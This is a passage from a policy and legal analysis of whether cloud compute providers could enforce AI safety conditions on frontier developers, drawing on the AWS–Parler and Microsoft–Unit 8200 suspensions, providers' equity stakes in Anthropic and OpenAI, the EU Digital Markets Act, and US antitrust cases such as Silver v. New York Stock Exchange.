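+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings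 to plan air strikes in Gaza, while others said the recordings had helped prevent attacks on Israelis.

Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance. Its engineers had worked with the unit almost daily to design a separate area of Azure, and an intelligence source said Microsoft's Israeli executives could easily have guessed what was stored there. But the unit was not supposed to tell them exactly what it was, and Microsoft maintained that the work was about cybersecurity.

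An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the military used Azure to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct another review, with technical help from a consultancy. It also said that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the outcome to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He said that Microsoft would not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation because it respected their privacy. The reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including its account of Azure storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its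 sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, 50 days after the *Guardian* published its report. It continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group of Microsoft employees and others, welcomed the decision but said most of the contract with the Israeli military remained in place.

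By then, much of the data was probably gone. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the *Guardian*'s finding that the unit hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre after the August report. Sources said the data might be going to AWS, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions. The EFF, a digital rights group, says it also asked Amazon for information and received no acknowledgement.

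In June 2026, *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026) reported that Microsoft would check security agencies around the world more strictly before serving them and open new channels for employees to report concerns. If employees trust them, these channels could help Microsoft discover misuse without reading customers' files.

### The two cases on the five questions

| Question | AWS and Parler | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
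| --- | --- | --- |
| Could the provider detect the breach? | Yes, because anyone could read the posts, but AWS waited for complaints | Only in part, and only after journalists had published leaked documents |
| Did refusal hurt? | Yes, Parler lost its main service for over a month | Probably not much |
| Did the provider profit from being lax? | Yes, from fees and possible further sales | Yes, Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years |
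| Could the customer go elsewhere? | Yes, but large hosts turned it away | Yes, it reportedly moved data soon after the press report |
| Who checked the provider? | A court, which asked mainly whether AWS had kept to its contract | Nobody with power to overrule Microsoft, though journalists, employees and investors pressed it to act |

Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) cites analysts who expected the cutoff to make intelligence work less efficient for a while without paralysing it. A military unit can buy its own servers if every cloud company refuses it. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure in the first place.

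Of the issues these cases raise, detection matters most for AI. A developer's safety tests are hidden from its cloud provider, as the stored phone calls were, while Parler's posts were public. Microsoft had unusually close contact with Unit 8200 and still needed outside sources to learn about the calls. A provider that promises not to inspect its customers' data will probably learn about a skipped safety test in the same way, from a whistleblower or a reporter.

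In both cases the provider acted only after the alleged harm. AWS suspended Parler after people had died at the Capitol, and Microsoft acted years after Unit 8200 began moving its recordings to Azure. A safety condition for frontier AI is meant to work before a developer trains or releases a dangerous model, when there may be no victims or scandal to make the provider act.

### Parler and Unit 8200 were small customers

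Parler said it had been worth about $1 billion just before the suspension. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon total $110 billion over ten years, or $11 billion a year, which is about eleven times Parler's claimed value.

The gap is also wide for Microsoft. If "hundreds of millions" over five years means $500 million, Unit 8200 was worth about $100 million a year to the company. Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion over about 6.7 years, or roughly $6.7 billion a year, about 67 times as much.

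If Amazon cut off Anthropic and Anthropic stopped paying, Amazon would lose about $30 million a day. Chips designed or reserved for Anthropic would also sit idle until Amazon found another customer for them. AWS and Microsoft gave up much less money when they cut off Parler and the Israeli military unit, and each faced public criticism that could have cost it other business. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence that a provider would turn away a customer as large as Anthropic.

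A large developer would also find it harder to switch providers. SkySilk could host a social network, but few companies have tens of thousands of linked AI chips to spare. A developer that lost its largest supplier might have to wait months for a replacement, even if other providers wanted its business. Refusal could hurt a frontier developer more than it hurt Unit 8200. This gives a provider more power than the Israeli case suggests, but it also makes a mistaken refusal more damaging.

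A provider could use that power without closing the whole account. It could withhold the next block of chips until the developer has completed its tests, while still running the models other businesses rely on. Microsoft's partial cut-off shows that a large cloud provider can separate services this way, though it also let Microsoft keep most of its revenue from the Israeli military.

### Safety conditions in current terms

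Cloud firms' acceptable-use rules grew partly out of the fight against junk email. CloudPundit's *Terms of Service* (2021) says that many internet providers at first did not think spam was their responsibility, and some spammers paid their bills and bought a lot of bandwidth. Network operators gradually concluded that spammers were bad for business, and larger providers began pressing smaller ones to remove them. Providers had a reason to act because spam harmed their own networks and customers, whereas an AI model with poor safeguards may do no such harm to the company that rents out the chips.

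The main compute providers' standard terms still reflect this history. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave all prohibit unlawful use and various kinds of harmful or insecure activity, but none appears to require a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety policy or pass an outside evaluation before renting chips.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have separate rules for AI services that come closer to safety conditions. Under Microsoft's code of conduct, for example, customers are supposed to test the applications they build on its AI services and make sure people can oversee them. But these rules are for businesses that use AI tools and models sold through the cloud. They do not set a standard for a developer that rents bare chips to train its own model.

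A provider could still try to use its general terms. Parler's agreement let AWS suspend any customer whose use endangered the security of a third party, and AWS could argue that this covers a model that helps people attack computer systems. The argument might succeed after an accident, but it would be much weaker before one, because a ban on harmful use does not specify which tests to run, what results are good enough or when to report them. A developer could reasonably say that it never agreed to such requirements.

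Frontier developers also negotiate their own contracts, which may be stricter or looser than the published terms. No provider has publicly refused or suspended compute because a frontier developer failed to meet a safety condition. One may have done so privately during negotiations, but other developers would not learn from a secret refusal what they have to do.

AWS rarely used even its ordinary powers. It told Congress that in 2020, out of millions of customers, it had acted against content or resources linked to about 75 accounts, not counting spam, malware and phishing. By its own count, it had terminated no customers for prohibited content since 2017, because it classed Parler as suspended. Parler disputed that description because AWS had offered to help it move its data elsewhere and, according to Parler, had said nothing could restore the service.

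### Notice, reasons and appeal

Many people who disliked Parler were still uncomfortable with how easily AWS removed it. Quartz's *Amazon's Parler ban displays Big Tech's power over online speech* points out that Amazon, Apple and Google pushed Parler off the web within days, whereas the US government spent months in 2020 failing to make companies stop serving TikTok. After Microsoft's decision, Lawfare observed that private companies now hold "kill switches" over government surveillance and this power brings new responsibilities.

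The objection is mainly about procedure. Before FINRA can expel a broker, it has to bring charges and hold a hearing, and the broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. Parler got about a day's notice. AWS emailed Parler its reasons, with examples of the posts, but AWS's own trust and safety team investigated the customer, chose the penalty and considered any appeal. AWS told Congress that everyone on the team was an AWS employee. A developer in Parler's position might have to persuade the same people who had just cut it off, at a company that may sell competing models.

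Defenders of the cloud firms reply that customers agree to the terms in advance and can sue if a provider breaks them. They add that a firm will lose business to competitors if it cuts off customers unfairly. On this view, Parler had a chance to make its case in court and lost because it had broken its contract.

That protection did little for Parler. The court asked whether Parler had broken AWS's rules, and did not consider whether 31 hours was fair or whether a milder penalty would have sufficed. Parler also could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which limits only the government. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that every hosting agreement reserves the right to suspend service, so customers rarely win such claims. A court can do little to restrain a provider whose contract lets it act immediately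 on a broad ground like "otherwise objectionable".

A frontier developer has far better protection because it can negotiate a long period to fix any breach, a precise definition of what counts as one, and a neutral arbitrator. A provider that wrongly suspended a contract worth $11 billion a year could also owe very large damages. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules, but a large developer would have experts ready to testify that its tests were adequate. The provider's lawyers would probably advise it to wait. Private contracts may therefore protect the largest developers so well that a safety condition is hard to enforce, even though they give small customers too little protection.

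Some critics want to require cloud firms to serve every lawful customer, which would prevent arbitrary refusals but also rule out voluntary safety conditions. A better approach would let firms refuse customers but make those refusals easier to challenge. Firms could publish their conditions in advance, tell a developer in writing which one it had broken, and let someone outside the company review the decision within days.

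Advance notice, however, can prolong harm or give a customer time to move elsewhere. Thirty more days online would have left Parler hosting threats in the run-up to a presidential inauguration. Unit 8200 reportedly moved data out of Azure soon after the *Guardian*'s report, before Microsoft had disabled anything. A developer that expected to be cut off could likewise copy its model to another provider.

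Briefly suspending a training run before the review would reduce that risk without doing too much harm. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can usually resume where they stopped, although they lose time and may still have to pay for idle chips. Suspending a model that hospitals or software companies already use would do much more harm to outsiders. A provider should need stronger evidence to suspend a model in use, unless it is already causing serious damage.

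## Cloud firms as investors, suppliers and rivals of AI developers

A compute provider weighing the evidence for suspending a developer may own part of that developer, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic writes in its IPO prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). A cloud firm policing a company it partly owns would reverse the arrangement at Nasdaq and the NYSE, where dealers and brokers owned the bodies that policed them.

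### Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. The two companies had paid roughly $51 billion between them. Amazon also holds loans to Anthropic that it can convert into shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

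Anthropic created these shares as a separate class without votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners", so Amazon and Google cannot use them to elect directors or outvote the founders. But both companies have influence through their funding agreements. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes contracts under which Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity. The targets are blacked out in the public copies.

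Terms like these reward fast growth. If Anthropic held back a model for several months of safety tests, it might miss a revenue target and lose some of the money. The terms also show that a supplier that cares about a result can write measurable conditions into its agreements with a frontier developer.

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI has raised more money since, so Microsoft's share is probably smaller now. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the following quarter it recorded $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, which gives it a financial interest in two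 competing developers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition agencies, published a staff report on these partnerships in January 2025. FTC staff found that the cloud firms had obtained rights to share in the developers' revenue and to be consulted on some decisions, and that the developers had to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud. They worried that these terms would make it harder for developers to switch providers and would give cloud firms sensitive information about companies they compete with. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the agency's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared.

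### How much each side depends on the other

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed AI computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, all at full stated value. Anthropic's filing reports $900.9 billion in commitments, a total that also includes other purchases and leases, with $70.7 billion due within a year (EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

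OpenAI does not publish its contracts. The estimates below come from an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, as reported in Chinese by Yang (2026) in *Bernstein: OpenAI's compute infrastructure spending could reach $614 billion by 2030*. The percentages use AIStockWire's total.

| OpenAI's supplier | Value of contracts | Share of OpenAI's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | about $300 billion | 41% |
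| Microsoft | about $250 billion | 34% |
| Amazon | about $138 billion | 19% |
| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | 3% |

The contracts usually last five to eight years. Oracle's lasts five, according to *Oracle Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026), so it averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI could spend less, or spend it later, because it pays as data centres open, and some may open late or never.

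A developer's business matters far more to some suppliers than to others. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier with that supplier's annual revenue. The commitment equals 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and about 4% at Google's parent, Alphabet. It equals 39% at Akamai, a smaller cloud firm, and 63% at SpaceX. At the neocloud Nscale it is about 23 times current revenue, because Nscale has yet to build most of what it has promised.

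Amazon could therefore lose Anthropic's rent without serious damage to the company overall, but Nscale probably could not. Suppliers that borrow to build also have lenders to repay. Oracle declared its OpenAI contract fully funded after raising $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If Oracle suspended OpenAI, it would still have to repay what it had borrowed.

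### Developers that would be their own gatekeepers

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of their chips, so "refusing service" at each company would mean that one part denied chips to another part under the same chief executive and shareholders.

Outside providers have some leverage even over Meta. AIStockWire lists $65.2 billion of computing that Meta has agreed to rent, and a supplier could withhold some of it. But Meta could move its most important training run onto its own machines and use the rented ones for other work.

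If safety conditions applied only to rented compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to meet them, while three of their main competitors, which use their own, would not. This would be unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic and give them another reason to build their own data centres. A government could have a public inspector check the developers that use their own compute, much as Australia gave oversight of its stock exchange to a public body when the exchange listed on its own market. But the inspector would have to cover three of the five leading developers.

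### An illustrative calculation

The rent and share values below come from company disclosures. The profit margin, the fall in share price and the chance of a penalty are assumptions chosen to show how the incentive works, not to predict what any company would do.

Suppose a provider has Amazon's contract with Anthropic and Amazon's stake in it. It discovers that the developer has skipped a required safety test, and must decide whether to suspend the developer's chips for six months. Suspension costs the provider

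*L* = (*R* × *m* × *t*) + (*S* × *d*)

where *R* is the yearly rent, *m* is the share of rent that is profit, *t* is the length of the suspension in years, *S* is the value of the provider's stake and *d* is the fraction by which the suspension reduces that value.

A provider that earns a 30% profit margin on rent of $11 billion a year would lose $11 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 = $1.65 billion in profit from a six-month suspension. If the suspension also lowers the developer's share price by 10%, the provider's $161 billion stake loses $16.1 billion, bringing the total loss to $17.75 billion.

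If the provider does nothing, it faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*. Suspension is cheaper only if the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, is greater than the cost of suspension, *L*, so the penalty must exceed *L* ÷ *p*.

| | Provider with no stake | Provider with a $161 billion stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a six-month suspension | $1.65 billion | $17.75 billion |
| Penalty needed if the chance of being penalised is 25% | $6.6 billion | $71 billion |
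| Penalty needed if the chance is 75% | $2.2 billion | $23.7 billion |

On these assumptions, the stake matters about ten times as much as the rent. The $10 million cap on fines in California's SB 1047 would have been far too low to affect either provider's decision. Fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act are among the heaviest available to any regulator and can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). For Amazon, that would be a little over $70 billion, roughly the fine needed to deter the provider with a stake if the chance of punishment were 25%.

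Several of the assumptions could be wrong in ways that change the result:

- **Margin.** Once a provider has bought the chips, switching them off saves little except electricity, so it could lose much more than 30% of the rent. If it lost 80%, the first part of the cost would rise to $4.4 billion.
- **Other customers.** When chips are scarce, the provider can quickly rent them to someone else and may lose almost nothing. Refusal becomes expensive when there is a glut. Bernstein's analyst expects specialised suppliers with costly debt to suffer most if the current shortage ends.
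- **Accidents.** Doing nothing can also hurt the stake. If the skipped test adds a 5% chance of an accident that halves the developer's value, the expected loss on the shares is $4 billion. This reduces the net cost of suspension to about $13.7 billion.

The best argument that ownership could make a provider stricter is that a shareholder planning to keep its shares for ten years does not want the developer to cause a disaster. But such a shareholder counts only harm that lowers the share price, and most victims of a serious accident would be outside the company.

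Legal liability could make providers take those victims into account. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage, and courts would make the provider pay for all of it if it had knowingly left the chips on. A provider with no stake would suspend the developer if the skipped test raised the chance of the accident by more than about a third of a percentage point, while one with the stake would do so only if the increase exceeded about 3.6 points. These figures assume that the provider could pay. Liability has much less effect on a neocloud that would go bankrupt paying a tiny fraction of $500 billion, especially if losing its main customer would bankrupt it anyway.

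The provider would also be more likely to act if the sanction were smaller. Withholding chips for two weeks would reduce its profit by about $127 million at the 30% margin, and investors might hardly react. With a 25% chance of punishment and no change in the share price, a penalty of just over $500 million would be enough to outweigh the lost profit.

### Lenient to a customer, harsh to a rival

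A cloud provider that rents computing power to an AI developer and owns a stake in it has two reasons to overlook a breach by that developer, but it also has a reason to find one if it sells competing models. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses that buy Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon has its own Nova models. If either company cut off Anthropic, some of Claude's customers would presumably switch to that company's products.

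At present, both Google and SpaceX seem to have more reason to be lenient with Anthropic than to be hard on it. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google $14.7 billion, on top of lost rent, and Gemini would have to earn much more profit to make up for that. The balance could change if Google sold its shares or needed the chips for its own models. SpaceX has a competitive reason to be hard on Anthropic because it trains the rival Grok models, but it would be giving up a customer whose yearly commitment equals well over half of SpaceX's revenue.

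A provider can also harm a rival without openly refusing to serve it. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may put their own computing needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". A safety condition would let such a supplier justify delays. It could ask for one more test or take an extra month to review the results, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being cautious or deliberately holding the rival back. It would help to check whether the provider holds its own models to the same standard and publishes the evidence.

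Safety reviews could also reveal trade secrets to cloud firms. These firms already learn about Anthropic's prices and commercial terms because they resell its models, and test results would give them details of what an unreleased model can do. A certificate from an outside evaluator would avoid most of this problem, because the cloud firm would learn only whether the model had passed.

There is little public evidence that cloud firms have abused their position against AI developers. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, argue that cloud firms' influence has on balance been good for competition, because their money and chips let small developers enter the market. They found "limited evidence" that the developers' choices had been unduly constrained. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, as did two telecoms regulators. The finding also covers a period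 when no provider was enforcing safety conditions, so it cannot show how providers would use the added power to enforce them.

### Whether several suppliers weaken a refusal

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, and roughly a third of that, $11 billion, goes to Amazon. The SpaceX agreements would add about $40 billion a year if they reach their ceiling of $120.5 billion over about three years, reducing Amazon's share to around 15%. Payments are only a rough measure of computing power, but they suggest that Anthropic could survive if Amazon alone refused to supply it. OpenAI would have more trouble without Oracle, which holds 41% of its contracts by value.

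A refusal would still hurt a developer more than you would expect from these percentages, because replacement chips are scarce. The developer might also lose its only cluster big enough for its next large training run, and splitting the work among its remaining suppliers would then be slow and expensive.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also stop selling a developer's models. Sales through their marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude on their existing cloud accounts, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A provider that both withheld chips and stopped selling Claude would put more pressure on Anthropic than its share of Anthropic's computing implies. It would also cut off its own business customers' access to Claude through their cloud accounts.

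Spreading the work also means that each provider has less rent to lose by refusing. But it makes each refusal less useful, since the other suppliers may sell the developer more. A provider that expects this has little reason to refuse first, and would want some assurance that its competitors would refuse too.

### A concentrated market and two proposed remedies

Few companies would have to give that assurance. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud market and run roughly six in ten of the world's AI data centres. By comparison, the three largest US airlines hold 63% of their market, and the three largest US banks hold 35% of theirs.

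Concentration makes gatekeeping easier, but it also makes a gatekeeper's power more dangerous. A regulator could supervise three firms much more easily than three hundred, and a developer refused by one of the three would have few alternatives, even if the refusal was mistaken or made in bad faith. Ramzanali recommends several federal laws to reduce this power, including ones requiring structural separation and neutrality.

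Structural separation prevents a company that runs essential infrastructure from also competing with the businesses that depend on it. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from transporting most goods they had produced themselves, largely because railroads that owned coal mines could favour their own mines over independent ones. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railroad could still carry coal for a mining company in which it only owned shares, which left a large gap in the law. A separation rule for cloud providers would have to specify whether it covers non-voting stakes like Amazon's.

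If the stake did count, removing it would cut the penalty needed to make suspension worthwhile from $71 billion to $6.6 billion in the illustrative calculation. Full separation would also give Google's AI developers an outside compute provider for the first time. However, providers would still earn revenue from renting out compute and be tempted to keep big customers happy. Separation could also make compute more expensive by breaking up teams that design chips and models together, and it would have denied Anthropic much of its early funding.

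Neutrality rules generally require infrastructure companies to serve customers on equal terms. Such a duty would protect Anthropic if Google wanted to favour Gemini, but it conflicts with voluntary safety conditions, which depend on a provider's freedom to refuse customers. A developer that failed a provider's safety test could argue that it was entitled to the chips because it had obeyed the law and offered the normal price.

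American railroads have this problem with hazardous cargo. They generally must carry it on reasonable request, even though an accident could cost them far more than they earn from the shipment. In 2009 Union Pacific wanted to avoid hauling chlorine long distances through large cities, but the Surface Transportation Board, the federal rail regulator, told it to quote a price. Government safety rules already covered the tank cars and their handling, and the railroad could not refuse the traffic because it thought the remaining risk was too high.

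Under a similar duty, a cloud firm could not turn away developers for failing its own safety standard, but it could still enforce a public one. A law might require equal service for every developer that holds a valid safety certificate, and forbid service to any developer that lacks a required certificate. The provider would then lose most of its discretion to excuse a partner or punish a rival. Ramzanali's list includes both neutrality and know-your-customer checks, which implies that a duty to serve can have legal limits.

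A looser version would let providers set their own conditions, including ones stricter than the law, as long as they applied the same conditions to their own models and an outsider could quickly review any refusal. The outsider would have to judge whether a condition was really about safety, which is hard when the condition also benefits the provider's own products.

### What the EU means by "gatekeeper"

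On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, the first time it had done so for any cloud company. The Act uses "gatekeeper" in almost the opposite sense to Kraakman, who wanted gatekeepers to shut out wrongdoers. It applies the term to companies that control access to customers, and its rules are meant to keep that access open.

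The European Commission designated AWS and Azure because of customers' dependence on them. It said they are the largest providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades and are difficult to leave because of their proprietary technology (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). The Commission relied on a broader assessment of their position because neither service had met the Act's usual numerical thresholds, as The News International reported at the preliminary stage in June (*EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Amazon said it would appeal, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google's cloud (Faisal, 2026, in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*).

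Both companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood says their duties include wider data portability and letting customers switch between software services offered through the cloud. The Act also forbids gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers, which could reassure a developer that had to show its test results to Amazon or Microsoft.

These duties do not require a cloud firm to check whether an AI model is safe, and the Act does not flatly forbid such checks. The Act explicitly requires fair and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud services. Amazon could probably refuse to serve a developer in Europe under a clear safety condition, although it could expect questions if the developer competed with Nova.

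Easier switching could make such a refusal slightly less effective by helping the developer move to another cloud. For a frontier developer the effect is probably small, because finding enough available chips is usually harder than moving the data. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits cloud services. If it adds a duty to serve everyone on equal terms, it will have to consider whether safety is a valid reason to refuse.

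## Silver v. New York Stock Exchange: when competitors may jointly refuse to deal

A compute provider that turns away an unsafe developer would like assurance that its competitors will do the same. But if it asks them and they agree, the refusal becomes an agreement among competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a business harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses.

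A provider that acts alone runs much less antitrust risk. Section 1 covers only agreements, and a company can generally choose its customers and its terms, although Section 2 could apply if a dominant firm refused to deal with a rival in order to keep a monopoly. Several providers can lawfully adopt the same safety condition if one publishes its terms and the others independently decide to copy them, but a promise to one another to keep the condition would be an agreement subject to Section 1.

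Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is called a group boycott, and courts may apply either test to it, depending on the facts.

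### The telephone lines to Dallas

Harold Silver started a bond dealership in Dallas in 1955 and added a second firm in 1958 to trade company shares outside the exchanges. Neither firm belonged to the NYSE, but both used private telephone lines to member firms because dealers needed prices quickly.

NYSE members needed the exchange's approval for such lines, and it gave temporary approval in the summer of 1958. On 12 February 1959, without warning Silver, the exchange decided to tell its members to disconnect him. By the beginning of March he had lost the lines and the ticker service that carried prices from the exchange floor. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials kept telling him that the exchange did not disclose its reasons. By his account, the share-trading firm soon stopped operating and the bond business shrank badly.

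Silver sued that April and died before the case ended, so his widow, Evelyn, carried it on. The trial judge found an illegal boycott. An appeals court then held that the NYSE was exempt from antitrust law because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to police its members' dealings.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the exchange. The Court said that without the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the conduct would clearly have been illegal per se, because competitors had jointly cut off a service that Silver needed in order to compete. The members had never discussed Silver, but they had agreed to obey the exchange when they joined, and the Court said this "blanket subscription to possible future restraints" did not excuse them. The same reasoning would apply to compute providers that joined a safety body and promised to follow its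 decisions.

The Act complicated the antitrust question because it required exchanges to regulate themselves, which sometimes means keeping members from dealing with an unreliable outsider. The Court accepted that the rule on telephone lines served this purpose. But the Act contained no express antitrust exemption, so the exchange was protected from antitrust law only as far as necessary for the Act to work.

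The exchange failed that test because it had refused to tell Silver the charges or hear his reply, and the justices did not see how this protected investors. In 1963 the SEC could order changes to an exchange's rules but could not review how the exchange applied a rule to a particular firm. If antitrust courts had also stayed out, nobody could have stopped the NYSE from using its rules to ruin a competitor.

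The Court thought a hearing would discourage weak accusations, correct one-sided information and give judges a record to examine. The exchange worried that disclosing its reasons would expose it and its informants to defamation suits. The justices replied that defamation law already gave such statements some protection, and that the exchange could limit a hearing to the parties and necessary witnesses. They did not say how good the exchange's reasons would have to be after a fair hearing. The exchange revealed most of its reasons during the lawsuit, but the Court never considered whether they justified the disconnection.

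Justice Potter Stewart wrote in dissent that the Court had turned an antitrust case into one about fair procedure, an issue neither side had argued. He also thought an exchange might sometimes need to act with "swift effectiveness" to protect public confidence. The majority answered that an exchange could hold a hearing quickly when it had to, and that the NYSE already gave hearings to its own members. Speed would matter more to a compute provider that believed a developer was about to release a dangerous model.

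### Immunity for supervised conduct

The Court left open what would happen if an agency did review an exchange's decisions. It faced that situation in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (1975). The brokers who founded the NYSE had agreed in 1792 to charge customers a commission of at least 0.25 percent, and exchanges had set minimum commissions ever since. Price-fixing is one of the clearest antitrust violations, and Richard Gordon, suing on behalf of small investors, asked for $1.5 billion in tripled damages.

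The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Gordon, holding that the exchanges' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law. The 1934 Act had let the SEC regulate commissions, and the SEC had done so. It studied the rates for years, pushed the exchanges to give discounts on large orders, and ended fixed commissions on 1 May 1975, shortly before the ruling. The Court reasoned that if antitrust courts could also judge the rates, an exchange might be unable to obey both a court and the SEC. Congress had left the SEC some power to bring fixed rates back, and an antitrust ban would have made that power useless.

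Justice Stewart joined the ruling but wrote separately, with Justice Brennan, to limit its reach. He wrote that an agency's "reserve power of oversight" does not necessarily protect an exchange's rules from antitrust law.

*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) went further. Sixty investors had sued ten investment banks over several hundred share offerings during the dot-com boom. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell popular new shares only to buyers who promised to purchase more at rising prices, pay very high commissions or take less attractive shares as well. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether antitrust law and securities law were "clearly incompatible" in this area, and drew four considerations from its earlier cases:

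- whether a regulator has authority to supervise the conduct
- whether it actually uses that authority
- whether applying both laws would risk conflicting requirements
- whether the conduct lies squarely within the area the regulatory law covers

The investors argued there was no conflict, because the SEC already disapproved of what the banks had done. The Court still dismissed their claims. Banks have to cooperate to sell a new share issue, and the discussions the SEC allows are hard to distinguish from those it forbids. Juries around the country would sometimes get the distinction wrong, and banks would respond by avoiding useful cooperation too. The Court also saw less need for antitrust suits, because the SEC enforced its own rules and had to consider competition when it wrote them, and investors could still sue under securities law.

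That reasoning depends heavily on the regulator being competent. In the 1990s, antitrust suits helped expose and punish a pricing convention among Nasdaq dealers that the dealers' own regulator had ignored. If *Credit Suisse* had been decided before those suits, the dealers would at least have had a better argument for dismissal.

### Expulsion from a buying cooperative

No law requires most businesses to regulate themselves. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply shops bought merchandise. In 1978 its members voted to expel one of them, Pacific Stationery, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific believed they were punishing it for also running a wholesale business. Northwest said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific could still buy from Northwest at the normal price, but it lost its yearly share of the profits,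 which had been about $10,000.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a cooperative of stationers had expelled Pacific without a hearing. An appeals court relied on *Silver* to hold that the lack of a hearing made the expulsion illegal per se. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that the hearing had mattered in *Silver* because the NYSE wanted protection under the 1934 Act and had acted too unfairly to deserve it. The cooperative had no such Act to rely on. If its boycott was illegal per se, "no amount of procedural protection would save it", and if the expulsion was otherwise lawful, the lack of a hearing did not make it illegal.

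The justices looked instead at what Pacific had lost. They said the per se rule should apply to a cooperative's expulsion of a member only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to effective competition. Pacific had not tried to show either. In the boycotts the Court had condemned per se, the companies had generally tried to disadvantage competitors. They had often dominated their market and cut off a supply the victim needed, and they usually had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A boycott did not need all these features to be illegal per se.

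### If three hyperscalers agreed on outside testing

Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft sign an agreement not to rent a large cluster to any developer that refuses to let an outside evaluator test its most capable models. One developer refuses, takes six months to find another cluster, and loses $2 billion in profit.

The developer would have little trouble proving an agreement, because the companies signed one. If the developer won, a court would triple its damages to $6 billion, and it could collect the whole amount from any one of the three companies. Even a one-in-five chance of losing would cost the group an expected $1.2 billion.

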